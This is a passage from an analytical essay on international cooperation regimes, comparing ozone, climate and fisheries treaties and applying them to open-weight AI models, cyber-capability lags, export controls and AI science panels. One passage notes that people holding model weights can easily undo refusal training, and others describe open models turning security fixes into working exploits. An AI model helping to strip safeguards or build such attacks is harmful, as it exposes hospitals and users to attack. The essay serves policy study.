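The experts judged whether members had followed the rules and whether the problem had improved, and separately whether the regime had caused this. States met or exceeded a regime's requirements in 80 instances, and in 52 of these the experts thought the regime had a large influence on their behaviour. Where problems improved considerably under regimes that decided by consensus, the experts rated the regime's influence as very strong in 26% of cases and significant in another 44%. These regimes did better than sceptics of consensus would predict. But the database does not compare results with a collective optimum, so its standard is lower than the Oslo-Seattle project's.

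High compliance can also mean that a treaty required little. Castro recounts a 1996 argument by George Downs and colleagues that states may comply without much enforcement because most agreements require only small adjustments, leaving little reason to cheat. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn concluded that neither this argument nor its main rival, which attributes non-compliance to incapacity and misunderstanding, could explain the pattern in their data. They found that compliance depended on a mix of incentives, design, the rule of law and legitimacy.

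### How much structure explains

In the 2011 paper, Underdal, Breitmeier and Young ran similar tests on both datasets. The table gives average partial correlations, which measure how closely a factor is associated with success after allowing for one other factor at a time. Zero means no association, and a negative value means success was less likely.

| | Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | Oslo-Seattle: problem solving | Database: compliance | Database: improvement in the problem |
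|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malignancy | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Majority decisions | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power favours states that want action | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much variation it accounts for. By that measure, uncertainty explains 4% to 13% of the variation that malignancy leaves unexplained, and malignancy explains 1% to 10% of what uncertainty leaves unexplained. Both effects run in the direction theory predicts in both datasets. But most of the difference between successful and unsuccessful regimes must come from other factors or from errors in the scores.

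A second test combined uncertainty, malignancy, decision rules and power in a single model of the database. On a scale from 0 to 1, Breitmeier and colleagues report a fit of 0.28 for compliance and only 0.05 for improvement in the problem. The model predicted 63% of improvement outcomes correctly, compared with about half for a coin toss. The two structural features, uncertainty and malignancy, cannot have explained more by themselves than the full model did, and neither project gives a separate figure for their share.

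The depth and density of a regime's rules (roughly, how demanding and how numerous they were) made a larger difference. Adding a measure of them raised the fit to 0.54 for compliance and 0.18 for improvement in the problem. Legally binding rules had little connection with compliance and were associated with smaller improvements. Neither enforcement nor a more supportive approach to compliance was clearly better. These results offer little support for the assumption that a serious AI agreement must be a binding treaty with penalties.

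The strongest practical finding is that regimes rarely succeeded without a good understanding of the problem, though understanding alone was not enough. In the Oslo-Seattle data, all but one of the combinations of conditions that led to high effectiveness included a good understanding. In the database, all of them did. Regimes that improved people's knowledge also tended to do better, so states can change this part of a problem's structure. For AI, this favours spending on shared evaluations and incident data even before governments agree on limits.

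The models also failed to predict any of the cases in which a regime became less effective from one period to the next, though they correctly predicted between 55% and 82% of the cases in which one became more effective. Governments therefore cannot learn from this work what might cause an AI agreement to decay.

### The nearest thing to a test of fit

These averages give a single effect for each factor across all problems, but the idea of fit implies that the effect should differ between problems. The conflicting results for power may partly reflect such differences. When power lay with "pushers", the states that wanted action, regimes did better in the Oslo-Seattle data but slightly worse in the database. Some of the difference comes from scoring, since the two teams often disagreed about who held power in the same regime.

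The rest may come from the type of problem. In the database, the correlation between pusher power and compliance was 0.53 where the parties' interests were most opposed and −0.14 where they largely agreed. This makes sense, because states that already want the same thing don't need a powerful member to push them. Majority voting seems to follow a similar logic, since it helped mainly where pushers were strong enough to use it.

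This is the best statistical support for the idea that different problems need different arrangements, but it is fragile. Breitmeier and colleagues note that the pattern reverses if they measure malignancy by the parties' incentives to cheat rather than by how far their interests conflict. Game theory treats incentives to cheat as central to collaboration problems, so the pattern reverses under the measure that matters most for a theory of fit.

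### Does structure predict design?

States may also design regimes to suit their problems, whether or not doing so makes the regimes work. Barbara Koremenos tested the rational design conjectures in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' collection of treaties. The random sample matters because scholars usually study famous treaties, which may be unusual in other ways. Her sample covers economics, security, human rights and the environment, and she scored both the provisions of each agreement and the problem behind it.

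She found that design varies with the problem. About half of the agreements include ways to settle disputes, for example, and these are more common where states are tempted to cheat or are uncertain about one another's behaviour. This supports the view that negotiators respond to the structure of the problem. But states might choose a design because it suits the problem, because powerful members prefer it, or because everyone expects it, and the sample cannot be used to tell whether agreements with the predicted design achieve more.

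Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues point out in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that research on rational design mostly explains why agreements are designed as they are and seldom examines the consequences. They studied one consequence, how many countries ratify. In their data on more than 200 global environmental treaties, specific obligations reduced participation, while offers of financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes increased it. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference.

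They take this as fairly good news, because it suggests negotiators need not remove monitoring to attract members. A sceptic could reply that negotiators include monitoring only when they expect members to accept it. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never reach the negotiating table or may never lead to a treaty. The Oslo-Seattle project and the International Regimes Database have the same limitation, because they contain only regimes that states managed to create. Their success rates therefore don't measure how likely states are to reach an agreement in the first place, and most proposals for AI are still at that stage.

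### Why a successful treaty may prove little

Koremenos's success in predicting treaty design makes it harder to tell whether design works. A design may look effective only because states use it on easy problems, or useless because they use it on hard ones. Mitchell warns about this endogeneity.

Suppose states sign 100 treaties, half on easy problems and half on hard ones, and monitoring always raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. States include monitoring in most of the treaties on hard problems, where they worry about cheating, but in few of those on easy problems.

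| | With monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 16 of 40 succeed (40%) | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) |
| Easy problems | 10 of 10 succeed (100%) | 32 of 40 succeed (80%) |
| All treaties | 26 of 50 succeed (52%) | 34 of 50 succeed (68%) |

Comparing treaties on hard problems with each other shows that monitoring helps, although the bottom row alone suggests that it does harm. This comparison is possible only because ten of those treaties lack monitoring. If every hard problem led to monitoring, there would be nothing to compare. Mitchell doubts that structure ever dictates design so completely, since negotiators would then have no choices to make. He wants researchers to check in each case how much freedom the negotiators had.

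In his real example, he compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals with the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made the chemicals, but millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. That difference made the wildlife convention harder to enforce. It also influenced which enforcement provisions states adopted and what roles they gave companies and campaign groups in monitoring. A researcher comparing the two treaties could not easily tell whether the Montreal Protocol did better because of its rules or because there were fewer people to monitor.

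### Comparing tuna with tuna

Mitchell's first remedy is to describe structure in more detail, recording incentives, capacity, information and norms separately. A single score for malignancy may show how hard a problem is, but not which design states are likely to choose. A lack of capacity, for example, should lead states to offer help rather than threaten sanctions.

Mitchell would then compare treaties on problems that are as alike as possible. States have negotiated more than 50 multilateral agreements that directly regulate fisheries since 1950. He narrows these to agreements on high-seas fisheries, where fishing states can stop fishing and nobody else has the legal or practical means to keep them out. He then selects those on tuna, because similar international fleets catch it in different oceans for the same world market. Eight agreements manage tuna on the high seas, and six of them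 have entered into force. Changes to these agreements and their regulations provide many more than six cases to compare.

Some differences would remain, so the next step is to measure them. Catches and fleet sizes show how many states matter and how powerful they are. Stock assessments show how much scientists know, world prices show how tempting it is to overfish, and average vessel size shows how the technology has changed.

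The researcher can then see which parts of the design still vary. If every tuna agreement has a scientific committee, the problem probably requires one, and comparing the agreements can't show what a fishery would be like without it. But the agreements restrict fishing in different ways, including catch quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons and limits on effort, and only some of the rules are binding. Researchers can compare the results of these choices.

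The definition of success must also suit the problem. An ozone treaty succeeds if emissions fall and stay low. A fishery agreement should first hold the catch below what it would otherwise have been, then allow it to rise above that level once the stock has recovered. A study that used smaller catches as its only measure of success would count the larger catches after recovery as a failure.

Even with these precautions, comparisons over time can mislead. If scientists learn more about a fish stock, members may adopt stricter rules and their fleets may catch less. The fleets may be obeying the rules, or they may be responding directly to the science and would have cut back anyway.

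Mitchell proposes this study but does not report results from it. He chooses similar species and markets because nobody has a reliable list of treaties sorted by problem structure, and he calls this second best to choosing cases by theory. Tuna also illustrates his point that two-player games are a poor fit for many-sided problems. If a dozen states fish one stock, no single game describes their situation. They face a collaboration problem over the total catch and a coordination problem over the format of catch reports. They may also quarrel over shares, with coastal states and distant fleets each favouring a formula that benefits them.

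Comparing tuna agreements could show which rules work best for tuna without anyone classifying the tuna problem. But applying the lesson to AI would still require a classification, because someone would have to say which features of the tuna problem mattered and whether AI shares them.

### Two atmospheric problems with different results

The ozone layer and a stable climate are both global collective goods that follow the sum rule, so only total emissions matter. Someone who classified problems only by the type of good would expect similar results for both.

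The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with a plan to halve the use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Within three years, members agreed to phase them out completely. Every country eventually joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, but some could do so easily because their heavy industry had collapsed when communism ended. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, so Kyoto had little visible effect on the problem despite good compliance.

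The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and asks it to strengthen the target over time. Nearly every country joined, though the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Kalfagianni and Young say it is not yet clear whether the agreement will succeed in the long run. Global emissions were still rising a decade after governments adopted the agreement, but nobody knows how fast they would have risen without it.

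Four differences between the ozone and climate problems could explain the contrast.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Small compared with the benefit, even for one large country | Large, with most of the benefit going to others |
| Substitutes | Available or close to it for most uses | Few and expensive in 1997, much cheaper for electricity since |
| Producers | About twenty companies made nearly all the main chemicals | Power plants, vehicles, factories and farms everywhere |
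| Trade measures | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with outsiders | None in Kyoto or Paris |

Costs and benefits explain why the richest countries began protecting the ozone layer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. Cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Meeting the Kyoto target would cost it about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage, but even a much larger benefit from Kyoto would leave a wide gap between the two treaties. In Olson's terms, the countries protecting the ozone layer were a privileged group, unlike those negotiating at Kyoto.

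Substitutes kept those costs low, but they were partly a result of the treaty. Chemical companies did little work on alternatives in the early 1980s, when they did not expect strict rules. Once regulation looked likely, they had a reason to invest, and those that developed alternatives early could profit from a ban on the old products. The regime therefore helped create a feature that looks like part of the ozone problem's structure, which weakens the objection that the negotiators merely had an easy task.

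The small number of producers made it easier to bargain and to check compliance, but cheating was still possible. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Governments could find the source because the chemical shows up in air samples. Training a forbidden AI model leaves no similar trace in the air, so having few developers would help less than having few chemical producers did.

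Trade measures and payments mattered most for countries that had less to gain. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, and joined soon afterwards. The trade restrictions and the fund influenced them at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Trade restrictions also suited the product, because a customs officer can stop a shipment of refrigerant. Almost everything a country exports causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar rule for climate would affect nearly all of its trade. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a tougher target in the next period, and Canada avoided it by withdrawing.

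The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol helps to separate the effect of the type of good from the effect of the circumstances. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many of the banned chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the amendment protects the climate, the same collective good that Kyoto failed to protect. It has binding schedules and trade restrictions, and more than 150 countries have ratified it, including the United States. The costs, substitutes and number of producers are much closer to those of the original ozone problem, and the regime was already in place. The comparison cannot show which of these mattered most, but it does show that the type of good did not prevent a strict agreement.

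Domestic law reinforced the difference. Kalfagianni and Young note that the United States wrote its ozone commitments into amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990, which passed with large majorities from both parties. Its participation in the Paris Agreement has depended on who is president. Low costs probably helped win those majorities, but once the law existed, the commitment no longer depended on each new administration.

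AI resembles the ozone problem in some of these respects and climate change in others. There are few frontier developers, and advanced chips are easier to control at a border than greenhouse gases. But restraint could be expensive for the countries that host developers. The chemical companies had a replacement to sell, while a frontier developer that holds back a model may have nothing equally profitable to offer instead.

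### Do the lessons carry over to new technologies?

Breitmeier and colleagues warn that models of collective action have a fairly strong record in environmental governance and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to AI. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that new technologies pose a distinct problem because the conditions for cooperation change as the technology matures.

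Rules made early in a technology's development tend to be weak, for two reasons. First, governments are uncertain about what the technology will do, what it will cost and who will benefit, so they find it hard to form clear preferences, and those that dislike regulation can use the uncertainty as an excuse. Second, only a few countries have the technology. They mainly see its benefits and want to keep them, while the others mainly see the risks or want a share of the benefits.

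Both obstacles shrink as knowledge improves and the technology spreads. But by then, companies, laws and habits have formed around the technology and are hard to change, which scholars call lock-in. States may then agree on binding rules, but those rules mostly codify what they already do.

Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. China and a handful of industrialized countries dominate the research, and experts struggle to define the field. International bodies have responded mainly with nonbinding guidelines and decisions. Poorer countries ask for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States resists rules that would burden its companies.

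Nuclear power illustrates the late stage. Reactors now operate in 32 countries, and governments know far more about accidents and waste than they did in the 1950s. The rules have become more binding, but their content has changed little. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on treaties about notifying others of an accident and helping with the response. The treaties did not cover prevention, and they largely gave legal form to existing practice. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety likewise turned voluntary standards into binding ones, with weak provisions for review.

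The argument fits AI well. Rabitz cites deep uncertainty about AI's risks and benefits and the concentration of research in a few places. Environmental problems also tend to become better understood over time, so he considers them the closest parallel. His account agrees with the Oslo-Seattle finding that conflict and uncertainty are most damaging together, and it adds a reason to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

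But Rabitz's two cases illustrate his theory without testing it. He chose them as typical examples of the two stages, and his claim that better rules were possible rests on judgments about what states would have done in other circumstances. His view of unequal capacities is also disputable. He acknowledges an older tradition in which inequality helps, because a small group of powerful states can create rules that end up benefiting everyone. The polio vaccine fits that tradition. Inequality probably helps when the leading countries fear the risk themselves and hinders when the harm falls on others.

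Time also may not reduce uncertainty about AI as it did for nuclear power. A reactor built in 1980 worked much like one built in 1970, so experience with the older one applied to the newer one. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so what evaluators learned about the predecessor may not apply. Governments could then face the early obstacles and lock-in at the same time, as businesses come to depend on systems whose successors nobody yet understands.

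The ozone treaty suggests that lock-in is not permanent. The chemicals it banned had been in use for about half a century and were built into refrigerators, air conditioners and factories around the world. States still moved from a partial cut to a complete ban within three years, because the treaty let them tighten its limits as the science and the substitutes improved. An early AI agreement could copy that procedure even if its first rules were weak. It would still need an equivalent of the substitutes, such as AI systems that do most of what businesses want and are easier to control.

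## Sorting an AI risk, tested on open-weight models

Lessons from ozone or tuna are useful for AI only if somebody can say what kind of problem a given AI risk is. Open-weight models are a hard test of this. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. Most releases leave out the training data and code, although people often call these models open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

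### One release, four categories

Published weights are close to a textbook collective good. Downloading them takes nothing from anyone else, and the developer cannot cut off people who already have a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they help research and innovation. Open weights can also help victims of an attack. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July breach after models hosted by other companies blocked the work. Knowledge of how to make open models safer is also a collective good. Private developers currently have little incentive to produce it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and the usual remedy for that is a subsidy.

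But harmful abilities spread the same way as useful ones. If a published model can write malware, any criminal can get a copy, and the model becomes what Young calls a public "bad".

Releasing an open model can also use up the time companies have to prepare. Companies can learn from a closed model which flaws AI can exploit, and they have until an open model catches up to repair them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls this lag "preparation time". It passes the depletion test, so the remedy is to delay the release.

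Third, a release can harm people abroad. A developer in one country may publish a model that a criminal in another uses to attack a hospital in a third. The developer loses nothing from the attack, so this is a transboundary externality, and the remedy is liability. Proving the developer's responsibility would be harder than in the Medicare case, because the harm depends on the criminal's decision and the developer has no record of what the criminal did.

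Finally, people disagree about whether openness or caution should come first. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which better evidence could settle. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

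It could not settle whether a government may require permission to publish a model. In the United States, it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections whether or not they do. People who regard publishing weights as speech might object to a licence even if they accepted the evidence of harm and received compensation, so this part of the dispute passes the test for a value conflict. The remedy would be mutual recognition, with each country applying its own rules.

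### Why the four remedies conflict

Suppose a developer can publish a model now or in six months, when defences will be better. Publishing now is worth 5 to the developer and 30 to other users, and causes harm of 12. Waiting reduces these figures to 3, 28 and 4. The world's net gain is 23 if the developer publishes now and 27 if it waits.

| Rule | Developer's payoff: publish now | Developer's payoff: wait | What happens | Gain to the world |
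|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Publishes now | 23 |
| Subsidy of 10 for any release | 15 | 13 | Publishes now | 23 |
| Liability for all harm | −7 | −1 | Never publishes | 0 |
| Compulsory six-month delay | Forbidden | 3 | Waits | 27 |
| Mutual recognition, and the developer's country allows release | 5 | 3 | Publishes now | 23 |

Someone who categorizes the problem as a collective good focuses on the 30, someone who sees an externality focuses on the 12, and someone who sees lost preparation time focuses on the drop in harm from 12 to 4. These categories can lead to opposite policies, since the subsidy rewards the same act that liability punishes. Liability corrected the containment problem earlier, but it does worst here because an open developer gives away most of the benefit and would have to pay for all the harm.

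Mutual recognition fails here, as it does for other activities that cross borders, because people in a country that requires a delay can download a model released elsewhere. In effect, the most permissive country with a capable developer sets the rule for everyone.

The remedies can work together. If the developer paid for all the harm and were paid for all the benefit to others, it would get 23 from publishing now and 27 from waiting, so it would wait. No government could measure those harms and benefits accurately enough to set these payments. But the example shows that choosing only one category is a mistake, because all of them describe something real.

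### How far behind open models are

A new ability in a closed model is a club good, because its developer can refuse or ban customers. Once an open model has the same ability, nobody can be excluded. Governments can therefore rely on closed developers to control access only during the lag between the closed model and the open one.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI measured only cyber skills. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven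 months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result for cyber skills.

| Tester | Skills | Open models tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Up to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 |
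| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

The gap has narrowed on AISI's measure but not on Epoch's general index, and some of these figures may understate it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, far behind the American frontier in offensive cyber tasks. AISI also warns that its result does not show how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

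Even so, a change of a few months in the lag can alter the structure of the problem. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model reveals. If open-weight models catch up in 6 to 10 months, defenders finish in time. If they catch up in 4 to 7 months, defenders may be up to two months short. Preparation time has then gone from plentiful to scarce, although the models, the law and the developers' motives may be the same.

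Some fixes have far less time than that. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users had received them. A delay of months would help the people who write fixes, but users would still be exposed while they waited for the update.

Price also affects how many people can attack. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for what one closed-model run costs. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2, but more attempts can sometimes make up for that.

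### Companies and states play different games

One objection to classifying a risk is that the classification depends on whose choices we look at. For companies, publishing weights is a way to compete. It can win users for a new developer and force established ones to lower their prices. Governments may see the same weights as a strategic asset and value them relative to what their rivals have.

China's policy shows the difference. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in August 2026, notes that Chinese companies supply nearly all up-to-date open language models and that the government already had the power to restrict them. It infers that officials had not been worried enough about security to do so. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on some advanced AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026)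 reports that the draft thresholds include training that takes 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls could therefore turn models above the thresholds from a collective good into a club good, from which China could exclude people.

The calculation threshold alone would not have covered recent open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. The leaderboard criterion could cover smaller models, depending on how the ministries combine the criteria.

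Classifying the problem separately for each group whose behaviour has to change answers this objection. Here the groups are governments, which negotiate agreements, and developers, which publish models. Two governments might both be willing to require a delay if each trusted the other to do the same, which is an assurance problem. Inside each country, the developer may still prefer to publish early because others bear the harm. The agreement then needs mutual checks between governments and an enforceable domestic rule that takes effect early enough. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

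### Labels that serve a purpose

People also choose labels that suit their interests. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organizations, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reports that the letter presents open models as a source of competition, innovation and better security. The signatories were in effect labeling open models a collective good.

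The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large technology companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. OpenAI signed only later. The article also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten both companies. The White House was reportedly considering bans on particular models on national security grounds.

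*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives this objection a theoretical basis. Officials' descriptions partly determine whether an AI system counts as a commercial product or a matter of national survival, so states compete over those descriptions. Max predicts that governance will fragment, with technical cooperation continuing in some areas and rivalry dominating others.

A self-interested label can still be accurate. Nvidia sells more chips if people run their own models, but Hugging Face did use an open model to investigate an attack. The tests for depletion and value conflict apply to a claim regardless of who makes it. Max also accepts that material conditions limit which descriptions people will believe. A system with many suppliers and ordinary customers is harder to present as a purely military matter.

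This reply is limited because a label can become true if governments act on it. If Washington treats Chinese weights as a weapon, Beijing has a reason to do the same, and both governments start to care about relative gains where they had not before. An analyst therefore has to record how the parties see the problem, even when they are wrong. Mistaken optimism also matters. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks many safety advocates mistakenly model international AI governance as a coordination problem. If states are tempted to cheat, a design that relies on their agreeing to a standard will disappoint those advocates.

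### A gap that moves faster than treaties

AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell by two or three months in about a year. Governments often take longer than that to negotiate a treaty, so an agreement based on a ten-month lag could be out of date before it took effect.

But copying weights will remain almost free, and a release will remain irreversible. A treaty could be based on these stable features and have testers update the lag. Before publishing an advanced model, its developer would have it tested to find out how old the closed models with similar cyber skills were. If defenders need six months and the matching closed model is four months old, the developer would wait two months. If the closed model is seven months old, the developer could publish at once.

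Under such a rule, people would argue about the measurements instead. The delay would be two months at the short end of AISI's range and zero on Epoch's cyber estimate, and developers would favour whichever test let them publish sooner. The rule would need a margin for error, because users can improve a model after they download it and AISI thinks its tests probably slightly understate what open models can do. These disputes would still be easier to settle than a general one about openness. The rule would also need China's participation, because nearly all the leading open models come from there.

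### Splitting the risk

The best reply to all three objections is to classify smaller problems instead of open-weight models as a whole. The first step is to separate models by capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies only to models whose dangerous capabilities are at or near the frontier. Most open models fall outside that group, and governments can treat them as collective goods without much further analysis.

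For the few that remain, the risk divides roughly as follows.

| Smaller problem | Whose behaviour has to change | Category | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little research on safeguards for open models | Funders and developers | Collective good | Public money and legal protection for outside testers |
| Too little time to repair flaws | The leading open developers | Common-pool resource | Delay based on test results, with early access for defenders |
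| Attacks on people in other countries | Attackers, hosting companies and developers | Transboundary externality | Prosecution of attackers, and a duty to test before release |
| Whether the state may license publication | Governments and courts | Value conflict | National rules for most models, and a shared minimum for the most dangerous |

Some of these designs are already feasible. Funding does not require a treaty. Legal protection for testers costs little, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that some major open developers do not consistently offer it. Hosting companies can also help, because the largest models need expensive computers that most attackers would have to rent. This control is temporary, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

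However well the risk is divided into four problems, a developer still has to make one decision about whether to release the model's weights. It cannot publish the part that helps hospitals and withhold the part that helps people attack them, unless researchers find safeguards that still work after users modify the model. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Until such safeguards exist, somebody has to weigh the four problems against one another.

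*Beyond the Binary* (2026) offers one way to split the problem. It proposes several levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and would let developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be mitigated. The industry letter warns against "premature restrictions". The two positions put the burden of proof on opposite sides, which matters because researchers do not know how much harm open models add beyond what closed models already make possible. More research may reduce that uncertainty, but who should bear the risk in the meantime is a question of values, so splitting the problem reduces the value conflict without eliminating it.

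The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not cover open models as of August 2026. A framework that reviewed only closed models would protect the public only until open models caught up with them.

### Other ways to sort AI problems

Several scholars have tried to classify AI problems more broadly, and their schemes lead to different predictions. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) classifies problems by whether individual and group interests diverge, whether the good is rival or excludable, and whether the outcome depends on one actor or many. It argues that cooperation is usually easiest when a good is excludable and non-rival, because suppliers can limit it to people who pay and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A closed model fits this description well. The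 scheme predicts that publishing the weights makes the problem harder, even if nobody's motives change, because the developer can no longer exclude anyone.

De Neufville and Baum are also more open to solutions that do not involve governments. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same work, lists regulation, markets and self-organization by communities as possible solutions, and says that no single one is likely to solve every AI problem. It adds that a race is not necessarily dangerous, but becomes so when a developer's interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety. The scheme helps identify easy problems, but recommending a mix of solutions gives little guidance on which one to use for a hard problem.

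Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* starts from the technology instead. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, an information technology like printing, and an intelligence technology, which he says includes bureaucracies and markets. Treating AI as an information technology leads to a prediction that the economists' table does not, that closed developers would keep only a temporary lead even if nobody published weights. Information is hard to contain, and merely knowing that something is possible can help a competitor catch up. A ban on open models would therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not stop it.

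Dafoe also predicts that two problems with similar incentives can differ in difficulty because of the institutions around them. Self-driving cars are fairly easy to govern because traffic safety agencies already exist and people broadly agree that roads should be safe. Moderating social media is harder because political groups disagree about what good moderation would be. Problems tied to military competition between great powers are the hardest. Dafoe models this competition as a standard contest in which two rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up. He calculates that a leader might accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war if they think winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. The figure depends on both leaders being rational and understanding the game, and Dafoe thinks a real race could be worse.

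*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (May 2026), an essay in a UC Davis law journal, compares AI with earlier technologies to identify different kinds of cooperation and coordination problems. It recommends narrow regimes for specific problems instead of one regime for all of AI, and suggests starting with armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. Its distinctive prediction is that states are more likely to agree on a narrower subject because they have less to bargain over.

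Dafoe's account suggests the opposite starting point, since he considers military competition the hardest thing to govern. The evidence so far is mixed. The talks on autonomous weapons are narrow but have not yet produced a treaty, while the equally narrow Cold War rules on military exercises succeeded because both sides feared an accidental war. A narrow subject probably helps only when the parties share an aim within it. For open weights, that would favour starting with a rule on testing models for their ability to attack hospitals or power grids, rather than a rule on openness itself, because few governments would want criminals to have that ability.

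## What the categories predict for existing AI arrangements

Governments and companies have made several arrangements for problems narrower than AI safety as a whole. Six of them deal with shared knowledge, common tests, harm across borders, restraint among competitors, warnings between rivals and access for poorer countries. These six offer a rough test of whether the categories predict anything. The main danger is hindsight bias, because anyone who knows what happened can usually find a category that would have predicted it. A fair prediction has to be based on how states handled other problems, such as polio or salt in the Rhine.

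### Two scientific panels

An accurate summary of what researchers know about AI risks is a collective good. It mostly follows the best-shot rule, since one good summary can serve every government. The polio vaccine suggests that a government that badly wants the summary would pay for it without waiting for a treaty, and that the others would read it for free.

The International AI Safety Report began in roughly this way. Governments agreed to commission it at a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the British government supplied the staff. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The experts decide the text themselves, whereas governments negotiate the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Negotiation is slow but makes it harder for governments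 to disown the findings later. The United States supported the first edition of the AI report but declined to endorse the second.

Under the best-shot rule, one good summary is enough and a second wastes money, so the rule does not explain why the United Nations then created another panel for much the same purpose. Governments also care who writes a summary, and a country with little influence over a report run from London may trust one from the UN more. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) foresaw some of this trouble. It proposed an intergovernmental commission to establish a scientific position on AI, and expected politicization and a shortage of research to be the main obstacles.

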